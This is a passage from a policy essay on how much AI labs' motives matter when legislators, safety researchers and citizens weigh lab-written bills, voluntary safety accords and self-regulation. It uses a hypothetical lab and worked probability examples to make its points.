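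Andreessen also wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants to promote fear of AI is probably a bootlegger. Nearly everyone who studies the danger full time would fail that test, whatever they believed. The same reasoning would count against Andreessen, since startup investors gain if AI regulation never comes. He conceded that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits.

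Yandle's theory is about two separate groups, whereas a lab with mixed motives is Baptist and bootlegger at once. The theory is also mainly about the danger of rules that are too hard on competitors. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would instead have made life easier for every frontier lab, including Anthropic's rivals, by letting evaluators certify themselves and making it hard to block a model. A legislator guarding only against the kind of regulatory capture Andreessen described could have missed this fault.

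### A legislator, a researcher and a citizen

A legislator might be considering the proposal in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. It would require qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for their ability to assist cyberattacks or biological weapons, to escape human control, or to automate research that makes those dangers worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

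The legislator needs to know whether the tests would catch dangerous models, who would choose the testers, and what the law would cost small companies. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses a scheme in which labs pay private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. An idealist and a profiteer could both support that scheme in principle but disagree about whether each lab may pick its own regulator. According to Lawfare, startups dispute Amodei's claim that revenue thresholds protect them. Their estimates of compliance costs are more useful to the legislator than any theory about Amodei's motives.

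The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a similar proposal from OpenAI this way. It found that the proposal's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. That problem would be just as serious if OpenAI had written the proposal purely out of concern for humanity.

A lab's profit from a law isn't a reason to reject the law. Suppose a bill would prevent $3 billion of harm a year and cost the public $500 million, of which $200 million would go to the lab that proposed it. The bill is still worth passing. But legislators should remove a clause that costs the public another $100 million and prevents no harm, even if the lab's lobbyists sincerely believe in it.

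So the legislator doesn't have to decide between the sincere, strategic and mixed accounts. Knowing what the lab would gain helps, because it suggests which clauses to read most carefully, but the legislator can usually work that out from the lab's business. Motive matters again if the bill leaves a decision to the lab, for example by requiring whatever precautions the lab considers appropriate. The legislator can fix that by tightening the wording.

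A researcher whom Tarn has offered a job designing safety tests has a harder problem. She expects the tests to show within a few years that Tarn should delay a profitable model, but she won't be able to force it to. She thinks there is a 30% chance that Tarn is strategic and would accept no loss, a 50% chance that it has mixed motives and would accept a loss of up to $30 million, and a 20% chance that it is sincere enough to accept a loss of $100 million.

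If the delay would cost Tarn $20 million overall, there is a 70% chance that Tarn will take her advice, and she mainly needs to find out whether Tarn's motive is strategic. At $50 million, the chance falls to 20%. Ruling out a strategic motive would no longer reassure her much, because a lab with mixed motives would overrule her too. She would need to find out whether Tarn's motives are mixed or sincere, perhaps by asking the staff what happened the last time somebody recommended an expensive delay.

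She could worry much less about Tarn's motive if the job were to make its models report their own mistakes honestly. Customers want that too, so even a strategic lab would use her work.

Tarn's published safety policy can't settle the question for her, because a lab can rewrite its own policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal account of the change that removed the company's promise to pause, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily have thought the company was committing itself irrevocably. The researcher's contract can protect her more firmly, for example by giving her the right to publish her results and to keep her shares if she criticises Tarn after leaving. She also has to consider whether her work would help Tarn build dangerous models sooner, which it might do even if everyone there is sincere.

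The citizen has the least information of the three and no contract. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on what he calls "super intelligence", agreeing to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as an agreement to press ahead, project optimism and follow the rule "police yourselves".

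A citizen asked to accept the accord instead of a law has to predict whether the companies will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. A strategic or mixed company might not, so the citizen needs to know that all six are sincere. If each company had an 80% chance of keeping an expensive promise, and they decided independently, the chance that all six would keep it would be about 26%. They probably wouldn't decide independently, because a company that saw a rival break the accord would have an excuse to do the same.

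Nobody can learn that much about six companies from the news. A more practical question for citizens is what would happen to a company that broke its promise.

### Can voluntary steps come first?

Karpf's case against self-regulation starts from the question of motive. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions. In his view, new technologies develop where the money is, and good intentions are predictably compromised when enough money is at stake. His remedy is for government to change what is profitable by punishing some uses of AI and rewarding others. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to enforce the rules and hold AI companies liable for harm. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR's only authority over Anthropic is authority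 that Anthropic can revoke.

Someone with a high opinion of the labs can reach the same conclusion. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes most labs as responsible and cooperative, yet recommends that the government vet their models before release. Labs can now choose whether to submit models to a federal testing centre with a budget of $15 million, and they "can walk away at any time".

Public enforcers have mixed motives too. Yandle concluded that regulators were trying to minimise risks to themselves, such as making a mistake or annoying a legislator. He cited a study that found the Federal Trade Commission less likely to act against companies based in the districts of members of Congress on its oversight committees. This weakens the case for giving one agency unchecked power, but it doesn't make voluntary promises any more reliable, and courts and voters can at least correct an agency.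 In *Send Them In*, Leicht looks for a middle way, in which the government would empower outside evaluators and guarantee their access to the labs. Evaluators with that guarantee wouldn't have to worry that a lab would stop inviting them.

The reply to Karpf is that voluntary steps can come first and make laws easier to pass. In the September essay that Karpf was criticising, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In November, he said he hoped to formalise the company's newer voluntary steps as well.

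At least once, a lab's voluntary safety practices have spread to other labs and then partly into law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that other companies followed within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy. California's SB 53 later made some of these practices compulsory. Anthropic welcomed the law because it would stop labs from quietly abandoning them as competition grew, which is close to Karpf's own argument. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills modelled on what the industry already did became law, while the strictest failed.

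That finding supports the reply, since legislators may be more willing to require what companies have shown they can do. But it also suggests that companies can keep the law weak by doing little, if legislators require only what the industry already does. Modest bills are easier to pass in any case, so the comparison doesn't show how much the voluntary practices helped.

Voluntary steps could even delay a law by making it seem unnecessary. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Congress will pass a law that would halve some danger, and no other protection exists, so the expected reduction is 30%. Now the labs adopt a voluntary measure that removes 10% of the danger until the law replaces it. If the measure lowers the chance of the law to 35%, the expected reduction falls to 24%. If it raises the chance to 65%, the expected reduction rises to 36%. With these numbers, the measure does more good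 than harm as long as the chance of a law stays above 50%.

So Karpf and his opponents disagree mainly about how voluntary steps affect politics, which has little to do with a lab's sincerity. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn its accord into binding regulation. The accord will have been a first step if that happens, but Karpf will have been right to worry if Congress cites it as a reason to do nothing. Anthropic's promise to pause is a discouraging precedent, because the company dropped it before any law required a pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* who had earlier written in support of such policies said that their value depended heavily on their turning into regulation, and that people should now expect less of them.

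### Which mistake costs more?

Trusting a strategic lab can do great damage because the lab will drop its precautions when they become expensive, and its models may be much more dangerous by then. If the public has relied on the lab's promises, there may be no law or inspector to stop it.

The harm in suspecting a sincere lab is less obvious. A sincere lab doesn't need credit to take precautions, but without credit it may lose recruits and customers to less careful rivals and have less money for its next precaution. Amodei's race to the top also depends on recruits choosing employers for their safety measures, and they will stop if they decide every measure is a trick.

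Suspicion affects labs with mixed motives more directly, because public credit for a safety measure can determine whether they take it. In the earlier example, the version of Tarn with mixed motives would accept a net loss of up to $30 million, so it took a $60 million measure that brought in $40 million. Suppose half of that $40 million came from public goodwill. If critics persuade everyone that the measure is a cover for self-interest, the goodwill disappears and the loss rises from $20 million to $40 million. Tarn then refuses the measure, which makes it behave more like the selfish company the critics described.

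Labs may also become less frank. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the scaling policy change by the research organisation GovAI, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. A lab that expects the same abuse for admitting a limit as for hiding one has little reason to admit it. GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, so critics can't simply applaud a lab for admitting a broken promise.

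How sure someone needs to be of a lab's motive depends on what they are deciding. If exempting a strategic lab from inspection would do nine times as much damage as inspecting a sincere one, legislators should grant the exemption only if they are more than 90% sure that the lab is sincere. Praising a lab for delaying a model requires much less confidence, because mistaken praise does little harm and people can take it back. People can also praise the delay itself, which may protect people whatever the lab's reason for it. Critics can praise the delay and still ask for the training plan, and legislators can thank a lab for admitting inspectors while passing a law that stops it from sending them away.
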